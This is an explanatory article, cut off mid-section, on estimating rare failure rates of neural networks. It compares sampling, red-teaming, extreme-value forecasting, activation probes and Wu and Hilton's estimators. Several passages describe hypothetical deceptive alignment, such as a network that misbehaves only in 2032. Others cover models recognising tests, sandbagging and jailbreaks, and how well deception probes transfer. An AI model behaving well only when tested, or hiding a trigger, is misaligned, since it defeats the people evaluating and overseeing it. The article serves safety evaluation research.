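# Mechanistic interpretability and guarantees about rare network behaviour, compared with testing and probing

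## Why is a rare failure hard to measure by running the network?

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a neural network shows a behaviour too rare to appear in a practical number of samples. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good on average over a set of examples. This leaves the rarest behaviour largely uncontrolled, because a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions once in a million answers still has an excellent average.

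The obvious way to measure how often a network fails is to run it many times and count the failures. But *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets for language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in testing can therefore still occur in use. For this reason, some researchers ask whether the failure rate could be worked out from the weights instead, by analysing what the network computes. Much of this work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the safety of advanced AI. Any such analysis has to be compared with counting, and elementary statistics gives the exact limits of counting.

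### The rate of failure

Write M for the network, so that M(x) is its output on the input x. An input distribution D specifies the probability with which each possible input occurs. A catastrophe detector C is a function that labels each output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The rate of failure p is the probability that an input drawn from D leads to an output with the label 1:

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] = E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D.

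E stands for the expected value, the average over all draws from D. The two expressions are equal because the average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the fraction of draws where it is 1. Wu and Hilton (2024) state the problem in this form in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses an AI engineering assistant as its running example. The assistant reads a project description and suggests an action, and a detector flags any action that would cause large-scale harm. Nobody yet knows how to build a reliable detector for this, so the example assumes one and suggests that a weaker but trusted AI system might fill the role. More modest detectors are easy to specify. To detect faulty software, Wu and Hilton describe asking GPT-4 whether code written by the network contains bugs and counting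 a "yes" as a failure. In every case, p measures how often the detector outputs 1, which equals the rate of real harm only if the detector is right.

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so one query can lead to many different answers. The definition still applies, because one can treat the random bits as part of the input (Hilton, 2025, *Low probability estimation*), but the randomness affects what a test finds. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. When the model always picked its most probable next word, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful answer. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer. The second figure is a share of requests, so the rate of harmful answers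 to any one of them may still be tiny.

A failure rate is also meaningful only for a specified input distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated artificial prompts from the vocabularies of several language models and estimated how often other models responded with extremely long or repetitive text. The estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution. The researchers advise treating such figures as controlled reference measures, not as forecasts of what users will see.

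### The error of sampling

Sampling, or Monte Carlo sampling, means drawing N inputs independently from D, running the network on each, and reporting the fraction of runs that fail. Each run is like the toss of a biased coin that gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The variance of one toss is E[C²] − E[C]², and since C² = C for a quantity that is only ever 0 or 1, this comes to p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging N independent tosses divides the variance by N:

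variance of the estimate = p(1 − p)/N.

The typical error is the square root of this, or about √(p/N) when p is small, since 1 − p is then close to 1. Dividing by p gives the error relative to the rate, about 1/√(pN).

The product pN is the number of failures one should expect in the sample, so relative precision depends on how many failures turn up and on almost nothing else. A hundred failures fix the rate to within about 10%, and a single failure leaves an error as large as the rate. For a test of N = 10,000 runs the figures are:

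| True rate of failure | Expected failures | Typical relative error | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 32% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1,000% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.00001 | about 32,000% | 99.999% |

Once p falls well below 1/N, the estimate is almost always zero. If a one-in-a-million failure does turn up among the 10,000 runs, the estimate jumps to one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high. The method is still unbiased, meaning that the average over very many repeated tests would be correct, but no single test gives an estimate close to the true probability. Wu and Hilton note that a sample mean of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

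The absolute error, however, is only one millionth if the estimate is zero and the true failure rate is one in a million. That is accurate enough for many purposes in statistics, but not for a system that will answer a billion queries, because it would fail about a thousand times.

More computing power improves the estimate of a failure rate only slowly. Estimating a rate p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100/p runs, so a rate of one in a billion needs about a hundred billion. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that favours the failure, then corrects the estimate for that choice. It can greatly reduce the number of runs, provided that one can find inputs on which the network fails.

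### What a clean test proves

A test with no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/N. Any rate above 3/N would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests, so a test with no failures in N runs bounds the rate at about 3/N with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

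With N = 10,000 again, a test with no failures bounds the failure rate at 0.0003, or about one in 3,300. If the system then answers a billion queries, up to 300,000 failures would be consistent with that bound. To reduce that number to one, the developer would need three billion runs without a failure, three times the number of queries in the deployment.

When a single failure is unacceptable, even an expected number of one is too high. At a fixed failure rate p, the chance of at least one failure in n independent queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A system that receives a million queries a day and fails on one in a million will fail once a day on average, and the chance of at least one failure on any given day is about 63%.

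The 3/N bound is nevertheless a formal guarantee. Its proof uses no facts about the network, such as its size, design or training, and does not require anyone to understand it. The proof does require the test inputs to be independent draws from the distribution that the network will receive in deployment. They must also be fresh, because if developers retrain a network on its test inputs until the failures disappear, a clean result on those inputs proves nothing about new ones. The 95% refers to the procedure, which over many tests will give a wrong bound at most about one time in twenty.

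We can therefore get a guarantee about a network's failure rate without looking inside it. Running the network on N inputs gives guarantees that hold for every network, but they can't bound the failure rate much below 1/N. The reason to look inside would be to get estimates that might go far below 1/N, which would need some other justification.

OpenAI's current practice gives an idea of where 1/N lies for a large developer. Before releasing a model, the company takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and generates a new one with the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report on about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments and set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or one in 33,000. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before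 release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a billion messages would contain about 5,000 failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a run of a million. For such cases, OpenAI still relies on deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

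### When the inputs change

Besides scale, tests also miss failures because of distribution shift, when inputs in deployment follow a different distribution from inputs in testing. Suppose a network fails on exactly the inputs that have a particular feature, and one test input in a billion has it. If one deployment input in a hundred has the feature, the failure rate is ten million times higher than in testing, even though the weights are unchanged and the test was valid for its own distribution.

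People can cause such a shift on purpose. Users search for "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, and the Alignment Research Center notes that they may put more resources into the search than the developers did. The passage of time can also cause one. Hilton imagines a network that behaves exactly as intended unless its input documents indicate that the year is 2032, when it does something completely different. Its failure rate is practically zero on today's documents but would be close to one in 2032. Testers could change the dates on today's newspaper articles, but a capable network might detect other inconsistencies in the text and keep behaving well. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* calls this case, in which a model behaves well only in training, deceptive alignment and treats it as a special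 kind of distribution shift.

Ordinary drift in what users ask seems much milder. Williams and colleagues predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 from conversations with an earlier model, and separated the error due to old prompts from the error due to imperfect replay. Their worst forecast was for using the browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of that error came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is reassuring about changes in prompts between releases, for behaviours common enough to count, but it is not evidence about attackers or about triggers absent from past conversations.

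An extremely low failure rate in testing is still worth knowing when the inputs change in deployment. Suppose the failure rate is p under the test distribution, and no input is more than k times as likely in deployment as in testing. Each failing input then contributes at most k times as much to the rate, so the rate in deployment is at most kp. With k = 1,000, the upper bound of 0.0003 from 10,000 test runs without a failure becomes 0.3, which is almost useless. A rate of one in a billion would become at most one in a million. A small enough rate under the test distribution therefore leaves a margin for changes in the inputs, but sampling cannot certify a rate that small.

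For the same reason, Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the rate on a distribution "wide enough" to give some probability to any input that might occur in deployment. Spreading probability over more inputs leaves less for each realistic one, so k grows. The Alignment Research Center concedes that inputs made by adding random noise may be highly unrealistic. It also concedes that the testers' estimate will miss any future input that a deceptive system can recognise but the testers do not know about and cannot produce. An input with probability zero under the test distribution has no finite k, and an exact calculation of p would miss it just as a count would.

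### Estimates from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal computations that produce it. Researchers study the network's weights and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to detect some property from a network's activations. It uses the network's internals, but like sampling, it relies on new inputs resembling the ones already seen.

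A mechanistic estimate is deduced from the structure of a network, without assuming that unseen inputs behave like seen ones. Such an estimate of p could in principle be far smaller than 1/N.

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the idea with a detector that flags an action only if its internal representation is too large in 20 specific directions at once. Suppose that for each direction, an analyst finds a feature of the network that pushes the representation that way and is active on one input in a hundred. Ten thousand runs are enough to measure each frequency to within about 10%. Multiplying the 20 frequencies gives an estimated failure rate of 10⁻⁴⁰, which no feasible amount of sampling could measure.

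The multiplication assumes that the features are independent. If all 20 activate on the same 1% of inputs, the true failure rate is 1% and the estimate is too low by 38 orders of magnitude. Ten thousand runs would reveal this error by producing about a hundred failures. If the features were more weakly correlated and the true rate were 10⁻¹⁰, the estimate would still be too low by 30 orders of magnitude, but ten thousand runs would almost certainly produce no failures.

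## How far do testing, extrapolation and probes get?

Random sampling is the simplest empirical way to look for rare failures. Developers also search for inputs that make a model fail, extrapolate from the riskiest inputs they have tested, and train probes on the model's activations. Any estimate deduced from a network's weights should be judged against these methods, some of which developers already use on the largest commercial models.

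### Adversarial search

Adversarial search, or red-teaming, looks for inputs on which a model fails instead of drawing inputs at random. People do some of this by hand, language models can write attacking prompts in large numbers, and optimisation algorithms can alter a prompt step by step to make a chosen harmful answer more likely. A single success proves that the failure exists, however rare the input is in ordinary use, and gives the developer an example to train against. With some hint of where to look, a search may need only a few hundred runs to find a failure that random sampling would almost certainly miss.

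The search can find a failure but doesn't measure how often it occurs. Eshra and colleagues explain that automated red-teaming shifts the distribution towards prompts that cause failures, so the share of successful attempts reveals little about how often ordinary prompts would cause the same failure. Jones and colleagues note that an optimiser can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can also miss failures that matter because it searched the wrong kind of input or got stuck at a local optimum. A failed search therefore gives no upper bound on the failure rate, whereas N random runs without a failure give a bound of 3/N.

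OpenAI has measured how well adversarial prompts predict real rates of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues tested a new model on "challenging prompts", which are real user prompts that provoked misbehaviour in the past, and checked whether its score predicted if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the prompts predicted the right direction 54% of the time, little better than chance. Replaying ordinary conversations did so 92% of the time. They also converted scores on the challenging prompts into rates by fitting a line through the results of three earlier models, but this only works for misbehaviour common enough to count in deployment.

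Models can also often tell when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could therefore pass nearly all of these tests.

It is possible to recover a rate from a search by keeping track of the probability at every step. Eshra and colleagues start with random prompts, keep the fraction with the most severe responses, generate random variations that are at least as severe, and repeat with a higher threshold. If F₁, F₂, … , Fₘ are the increasingly severe events, the probability of the last is

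p = Pr[F₁] × Pr[F₂ | F₁] × … × Pr[Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁].

If each factor is one in ten, multiplying six of them gives one in a million, and each factor is large enough to estimate by counting. Eshra and colleagues report estimates from as few as 200 runs. But the method needs a measure of severity that rises gradually, such as the length of a response. If a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a secret password, every wrong guess scores as equally harmless, so the search can't tell which guesses are closer.

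### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A random test contains more information than its count of failures, because some queries come closer to causing a failure than others. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, use this to forecast failures that a test was too small to show. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Language models compute a probability for each possible next word. If the behaviour is producing a specific harmful sentence, multiplying the probabilities of its words gives the elicitation probability from a single run, even if the sentence would never turn up in a sample.

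The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Draw m queries at random and measure the elicitation probability pᵢ of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score ψᵢ = −log(−log pᵢ), which increases with pᵢ.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative.
4. For a deployment of n queries, find the score that one query in n should exceed. Setting S = 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to the probability exp(−exp(−ψ)).

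Together, these steps imply that −log p for the riskiest of n queries falls as a power of n. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and the method predicts that it will halve again each time n grows tenfold. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then have a probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest in 100,000 would produce the harmful answer one time in ten.

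The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three families as the number of draws grows. Jones and colleagues assume that the maximum of their scores approaches the Gumbel family, for which log S becomes a straight line at high scores. They motivate this assumption by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and then test it empirically. The theorem does not give the number of draws needed, and the researchers acknowledge that a small test may not reach the extreme tail.

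For the main test, they chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries on each, designed to elicit instructions. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results on much larger sets, usually of 10,000 to 90,000. They also tried a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts their average errors, which they report on a logarithmic scale, into factors:

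| Quantity forecast | Extreme value method | Bell-curve baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | factor of 50 | factor of 240 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | factor of 20 | factor of 330 |

Forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error, and they occurred in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. These results concern the probability that the model produces one specific sentence. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled at least 100 answers to each query and looked for answers containing a key ingredient or step. The average error for the riskiest query was a factor of about 1.5.

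This is good performance for a method that fits two numbers to ten data points. A forecast that is off by a factor of 50 would be useless for a common failure, but it can still distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. However, the evidence is limited to deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests, with queries from the same source. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line twice as far on a logarithmic scale.

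The method also works only if the riskiest queries in the test fail for the same reasons as the riskiest ones in deployment. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a trigger that always makes the model misbehave. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including the trigger. If it doesn't include it, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line through them contains no information about the trigger.

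### How probes work

A probe tries to detect a failure as it happens. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes the activations at one layer of the model, which form a list of numbers xⱼ for each word or word fragment j of the text. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and averages over the text:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b.

A standard function then converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers collect texts labelled as positive (deceptive, say) or negative, and adjust w and b, but not the model, until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. They then use separate validation examples to choose the threshold above which the probe flags a text. A lower threshold increases recall (the share of positive texts flagged) but also the false positive rate (the share of negative texts flagged). Finally, they measure both rates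 on test examples that were not used to train the probe or choose the threshold.

A probe adds almost no computation, because it reads activations the model computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a prompted language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the running cost. Google DeepMind has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini. The best results came from letting the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model. This combination had a lower error than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of its running cost, though the error bars were wide.

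Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, partly because averaging over a long document dilutes a harmful passage. They designed probes that use the highest-scoring parts of the text instead, which fixed much of the problem with length. The new probes did not fully solve the problem of jailbreaks, and the researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

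### Do probes for deception transfer?

Deception is a natural target for probes because a deceptive answer can read exactly like an honest one. To get labelled examples, researchers need situations where they know what the model believes. In the MASK benchmark, a set of honesty tests, the model first gets a neutral question, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and then faces pressure to give a different answer. If it does, that answer is an example of dishonesty.

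Nobody has examples of the deception that matters most, such as a capable model hiding its aims from its developers, so the value of these probes depends on how well they transfer. Several 2026 experiments test this by training probes on simple lies and testing them on more elaborate ones. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, on plain true and false statements, then tested them on ten datasets of various kinds of deception. The researchers report that the probes detect intent, not particular content. However, they used 50 labelled examples from each of three test datasets to select the probe with the best average performance. They also give results for the best probe on each dataset, chosen with hindsight. Both ways of choosing a probe need labelled examples of the deception being tested, so neither is possible for a kind that nobody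 has seen.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trains probes on role-played deception and tests them on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The data come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Another language model labelled each response as honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and the researchers removed the ambiguous ones, which a probe in real use would also have to handle.

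*Rift* (2026) makes the most optimistic claim, reporting that a probe built on one family of models can detect deception in others. Activations from different models are not directly comparable, so the researchers describe each activation by its similarity to that model's activations on a shared set of 48 neutral prompts. A probe trained on Qwen also worked on Phi-3 and SmolLM2. But the deception came from templates such as role-play, and a model that deceives unprompted may have different activations.

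A probe may also respond to something that merely accompanies deception in the training data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) checks for this using honest and deceptive responses in eight styles, including pirate and Shakespearean. It also compares the probes with a classifier that uses only the words of the text, which shows whether the activations improve detection.

Rare failures also supply few examples for training a probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and for dishonesty on MASK, using one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples, instead of using equal numbers of each, raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by an average of 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty. When they tested the spam probes on text messages instead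 of emails, the same change reduced recall by 3 points. Having a language model write extra positive examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse. These methods all need at least one real example, so they can't be used for a failure that has never occurred.

### Why the flag rate is not the failure rate

Even a very good probe, with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, gives almost entirely false alarms when a failure occurs once in a million queries. A billion queries contain about 1,000 failures, and the probe flags about 990 of them. It also flags 1% of the remaining queries, which is about ten million, so only about one flag in 10,000 marks a real failure.

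The share of queries that the probe flags is therefore about 1%, ten thousand times the true rate. If the failure never occurred at all, the share would still be 1%. In general, with recall r, false positive rate f and true rate p, the flag rate is

q = rp + f(1 − p).

When p is much smaller than f, the flag rate is almost equal to f, which depends on the threshold the developer chose. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's jailbreak defences, reports a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with a threshold set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in a public dataset. The 0.1% reflects a decision about how many refusals users will tolerate, so it doesn't measure how often people misuse the model.

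Solving the equation for p gives p = (q − f)/(r − f). But the error in measuring q over N queries is about √(f/N), and this has to be smaller than p. With f = 1% and p = one in a million, even reducing the error to the size of p requires ten billion queries. Checking the outputs of one million random queries directly would give the same precision. The calculation also assumes that f stays constant. If a change in what users ask raises f from 1% to 1.01%, the flag rate rises by a hundred times the true failure rate.

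A probe is much more useful for deciding which outputs to check. In the example, reviewers should find about one failure in 10,000 flagged outputs, but have a 1% chance of finding any in 10,000 random ones. If they check every flag and make no mistakes, they find 99% of the failures while reading 1% of the traffic. Dividing the confirmed failures by the total number of queries gives a lower estimate of the true rate, and this estimate can be far below one in 10,000.

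An upper bound is harder, because it depends on the outputs that the probe did not flag. Checking a random sample of those is again subject to the 3/N limit. One could instead rely on the 99% recall, but researchers measured it on known failures, and it could be close to zero for a new kind of failure.

### Inferring the unseen from the seen

Testing, extrapolation and probes all infer unobserved behaviour from observed behaviour. Extrapolation needs the tail of the distribution to be smooth, and a probe needs examples whose activations resemble those of the failure. Both could fail on Hilton's hypothetical network that misbehaves only in 2032, because its riskiest queries today would show no sign of the change and developers would have no examples of it.

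Supporters of deception probes might reply that if a network is already planning to deceive its developers, and represents this in the same way as the simple lies in the training data, a probe could detect the plan before the behaviour occurs. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that this approach assumes coherent, detectable representations of this kind and that their existence is debated, and tests on instructed lies cannot settle that debate.

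A more practical reply is that these methods already work on frontier models. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about computer chips that surveys current monitoring, Anthropic's first classifiers for Claude reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Anthropic now screens all traffic with a linear probe and sends whatever the probe flags to a stronger system. These defences prevent harm even if nobody knows their exact failure rate.

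For failures common enough to count, the empirical forecasts are also hard to improve on. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for its replayed conversations. Even so, in the test on GPT-5.4, that method did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. An estimate from the weights would add little for such failures. It would be most valuable for failures with no earlier rate to copy and no examples to train on.

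## Which methods estimate rare outputs of small language models best?

Wu and Hilton made the main direct comparison, testing four methods on language models small enough to measure the true rates by brute force. Two of the methods search for inputs that cause the rare output, and two extrapolate from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. The search methods did best, but the better extrapolation method also clearly beat random sampling. Later work on the same benchmark suggests that the ranking depends on how the estimates are scored.

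### The task

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit as the output, so the only randomness is in the input. For a target token t, the task is to estimate

p = Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from D.

The target token plays the part of the catastrophe. Hilton gives "tree" as an example, which is harmless but easy to detect without error.

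The models were transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The inputs came from eight distributions, each producing texts of 21 to 34 tokens. One gave strings of hexadecimal characters, another English words in random order, and another a list in the pattern "A for American R for Return". The random tokens in every distribution were independent of each other, so the texts were mostly nonsense. The researchers developed their methods on four of the distributions and finalised them before testing on the other four, where the results were similar.

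The researchers measured the true rates by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. On hexadecimal strings, only 159 tokens fell in this range for the two-layer model and 135 for the four-layer model, so they used all of those. Each method could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs per target. An output with a rate of one in ten million has less than a 1% chance of appearing in that many random runs. The measured rates are also imprecise at the bottom of the range, since a one-in-a-billion output would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

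Wu and Hilton scored each estimate p̂ with a version of the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so an estimate ten times too low has the same loss whether the true probability is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁵. Underestimates are penalised much more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Because several methods often returned zero, the researchers first replaced each estimate p̂ with a·p̂ᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss on the other target tokens.

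### Searching for inputs

Importance sampling replaces D with a distribution Q that produces the target more often. If D(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of the input x under each, then

Pr[M(x) = t] = E[(D(x)/Q(x)) · 1[M(x) = t]], with x drawn from Q,

where 1[M(x) = t] equals 1 if the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. The weight D(x)/Q(x) exactly cancels the change in how often x comes up.

Suppose a model outputs "tree" only if three particular tokens fill the first three positions, and each does so independently with probability 0.01. The rate is then one in a million. If Q raises each of these probabilities to 0.5 and scales down the other tokens in proportion, one draw in eight gives "tree", and each such draw is weighted by (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008. In 1,000 draws we expect 125 successes, which gives an estimate of 125 × 0.000008/1,000 = 10⁻⁶. The typical error is about 8%, and random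 sampling would need about 140 million runs to match it.

Now suppose another set of three tokens, just as rare, also leads to "tree". The true rate is two in a million, but Q produces the second set only about once in eight million draws. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it and give an estimate half the true size. The method is still unbiased because rare overestimates balance these underestimates: a draw that hits the second set has a weight of about 8, which makes the estimate thousands of times too high. Q must therefore cover all the common ways of causing the output. Hilton contrasts this with ordinary adversarial search, where one successful input may be enough.

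Wu and Hilton's *independent token gradient* method changes the probability of each token separately. For position i, it uses

Qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ Dᵢ(xᵢ) · exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T),

where the score sᵢ(xᵢ) estimates how much the token xᵢ raises the target's logit, and the constant T controls how strongly Q favours high scores. The scores come from gradients, which approximate the effect of swapping one token for another. But the right scores depend on the other tokens, and so on Q itself, which means that the method has to improve both together:

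1. Set all scores to zero, so that Q is the same as D.
2. Draw 256 inputs from Q and average their gradients.
3. Use a moving average of these gradients as the new scores, and update Q.
4. Repeat for 256 batches, and average the importance sampling estimates from all of them.

Scoring tokens individually misses any effect that depends on a combination of tokens. For example, if the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are identical, no single token should get a high score.

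The *Metropolis–Hastings* method accounts for combinations of tokens by scoring the whole input. It uses Q(x) ∝ D(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T), where Mₜ(x) is the target's logit. Sampling from Q directly would require summing the scores of every possible input, so the method takes a random walk instead. At each step it picks a position in the current text, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance rule makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to Q in the long run. The proposals are adapted from an algorithm for writing jailbreaks. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks at once, discarded the first third of each, and reweighted the remaining inputs.

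### Extrapolating from activations

Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's activations or logits on random inputs and calculates how often the model would output the target under that distribution. Wu and Hilton call this approach "non-constructive" because it can give a positive estimate without finding an input that produces the target.

The simpler version, *Gaussian logit difference*, records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input. It fits a bell curve to these gaps and calculates the probability that the gap is zero. In practice, the researchers used a similar formula with four constants fitted to the true rates. The method is weak in the tail because rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ lie about 4.3 and 6 standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, where 65,536 samples contain almost no data. According to Hilton, the main body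 of the logits did not predict their tails well.

*Quadratic logit decomposition* came out of this failure. It uses the activations of the last hidden layer, a list of 512 numbers that determines all the logits:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record these activations.
2. Change coordinates so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Find the shortest vector in these coordinates that makes the model output t, and call its direction d.
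4. Split each recorded activation into a part a along d and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, and report the fraction of the n² combinations that give t.

With 65,536 samples, the method covers about 4.3 billion combinations, the same as the number of runs used to calculate the true rates. For each b, the values of a that produce t form a single interval, so the method can sort the values of a and quickly count those in the interval instead of checking every combination.

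The gain is largest when a and b contribute equally. In Wu and Hilton's example, a and b are independent and normally distributed. If the model outputs t when a + b exceeds a high threshold, the method needs about 1/√p samples, where p is the probability of t. That is roughly 32,000 samples when p is one in a billion. If the output depends on a alone, the method needs about 1/p samples, a billion in this case, which is no fewer than random sampling needs.

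The method also treats a and b as independent, although the change of coordinates only makes them uncorrelated. For example, if a is extreme only when b is too, recombining them will give the wrong rate no matter how many samples there are.

### Results

The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. The last column gives a typical factor of error, converted from Wu and Hilton's alternative measure, the squared error of the logarithm.

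| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers | Typical error, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | factor of 14 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | factor of 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | factor of 9 |
| Independent token gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | factor of 7 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | factor of 5 |

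The constant guess replaces random sampling, which would return zero for nearly every target. This slightly underrates sampling at the top of the range, since an output with a rate of 10⁻⁵ has about an even chance of appearing at least once in 65,536 runs.

Across the 24 combinations of model and distribution, Metropolis–Hastings had the lowest loss in 12, the token gradient method in 11, and quadratic logit decomposition in one, Spanish text with the one-layer model. Quadratic logit decomposition's advantage over the constant guess shrank as the models grew, from a 32% lower loss with one layer to 18% with four. The advantage may shrink further in larger models, though three models are weak evidence of a trend.

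The token gradient method also got worse as models got larger, which Wu and Hilton attribute to interactions between tokens. On the list pattern "A for American R for Return", the four-layer model can choose its answer by matching the last letter to an earlier one. The token gradient method had a loss of 2.30 on this pattern, little better than guessing, while Metropolis–Hastings had a loss of 0.55. But Metropolis–Hastings did poorly on Spanish text, with a loss of 2.31 on the two-layer model, compared with 1.10 for the token gradient method.

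Quadratic logit decomposition was barely better than guessing on hexadecimal strings and on capitalised Python tokens with the four-layer model. Using far more samples improved its results only up to a point, and they stayed worse than those of importance sampling, so the main problem must be the independence assumption. Wu (2025) reports in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* that replacing one of the two parts with a Gaussian made the estimates worse. He and his colleagues also tried to track means and covariances through the network layer by layer, but the true activations were too far from Gaussian.

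Quadratic logit decomposition needs fewer runs than importance sampling when there are many targets, which the table does not show. It uses the same 65,536 runs for all 256 targets, while importance sampling needs new runs for each target, or about 17 million in total. However, 17 million random runs would also measure a one-in-a-million output to within about 25%. Reusing runs matters less for safety, where developers may care about only one kind of catastrophe.

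Stronger samplers might have widened the gap. The Alignment Research Center says that existing methods such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo may have outperformed both of its importance samplers, but that it did not implement them because it was more interested in activation extrapolation.

### Scoring the raw estimates

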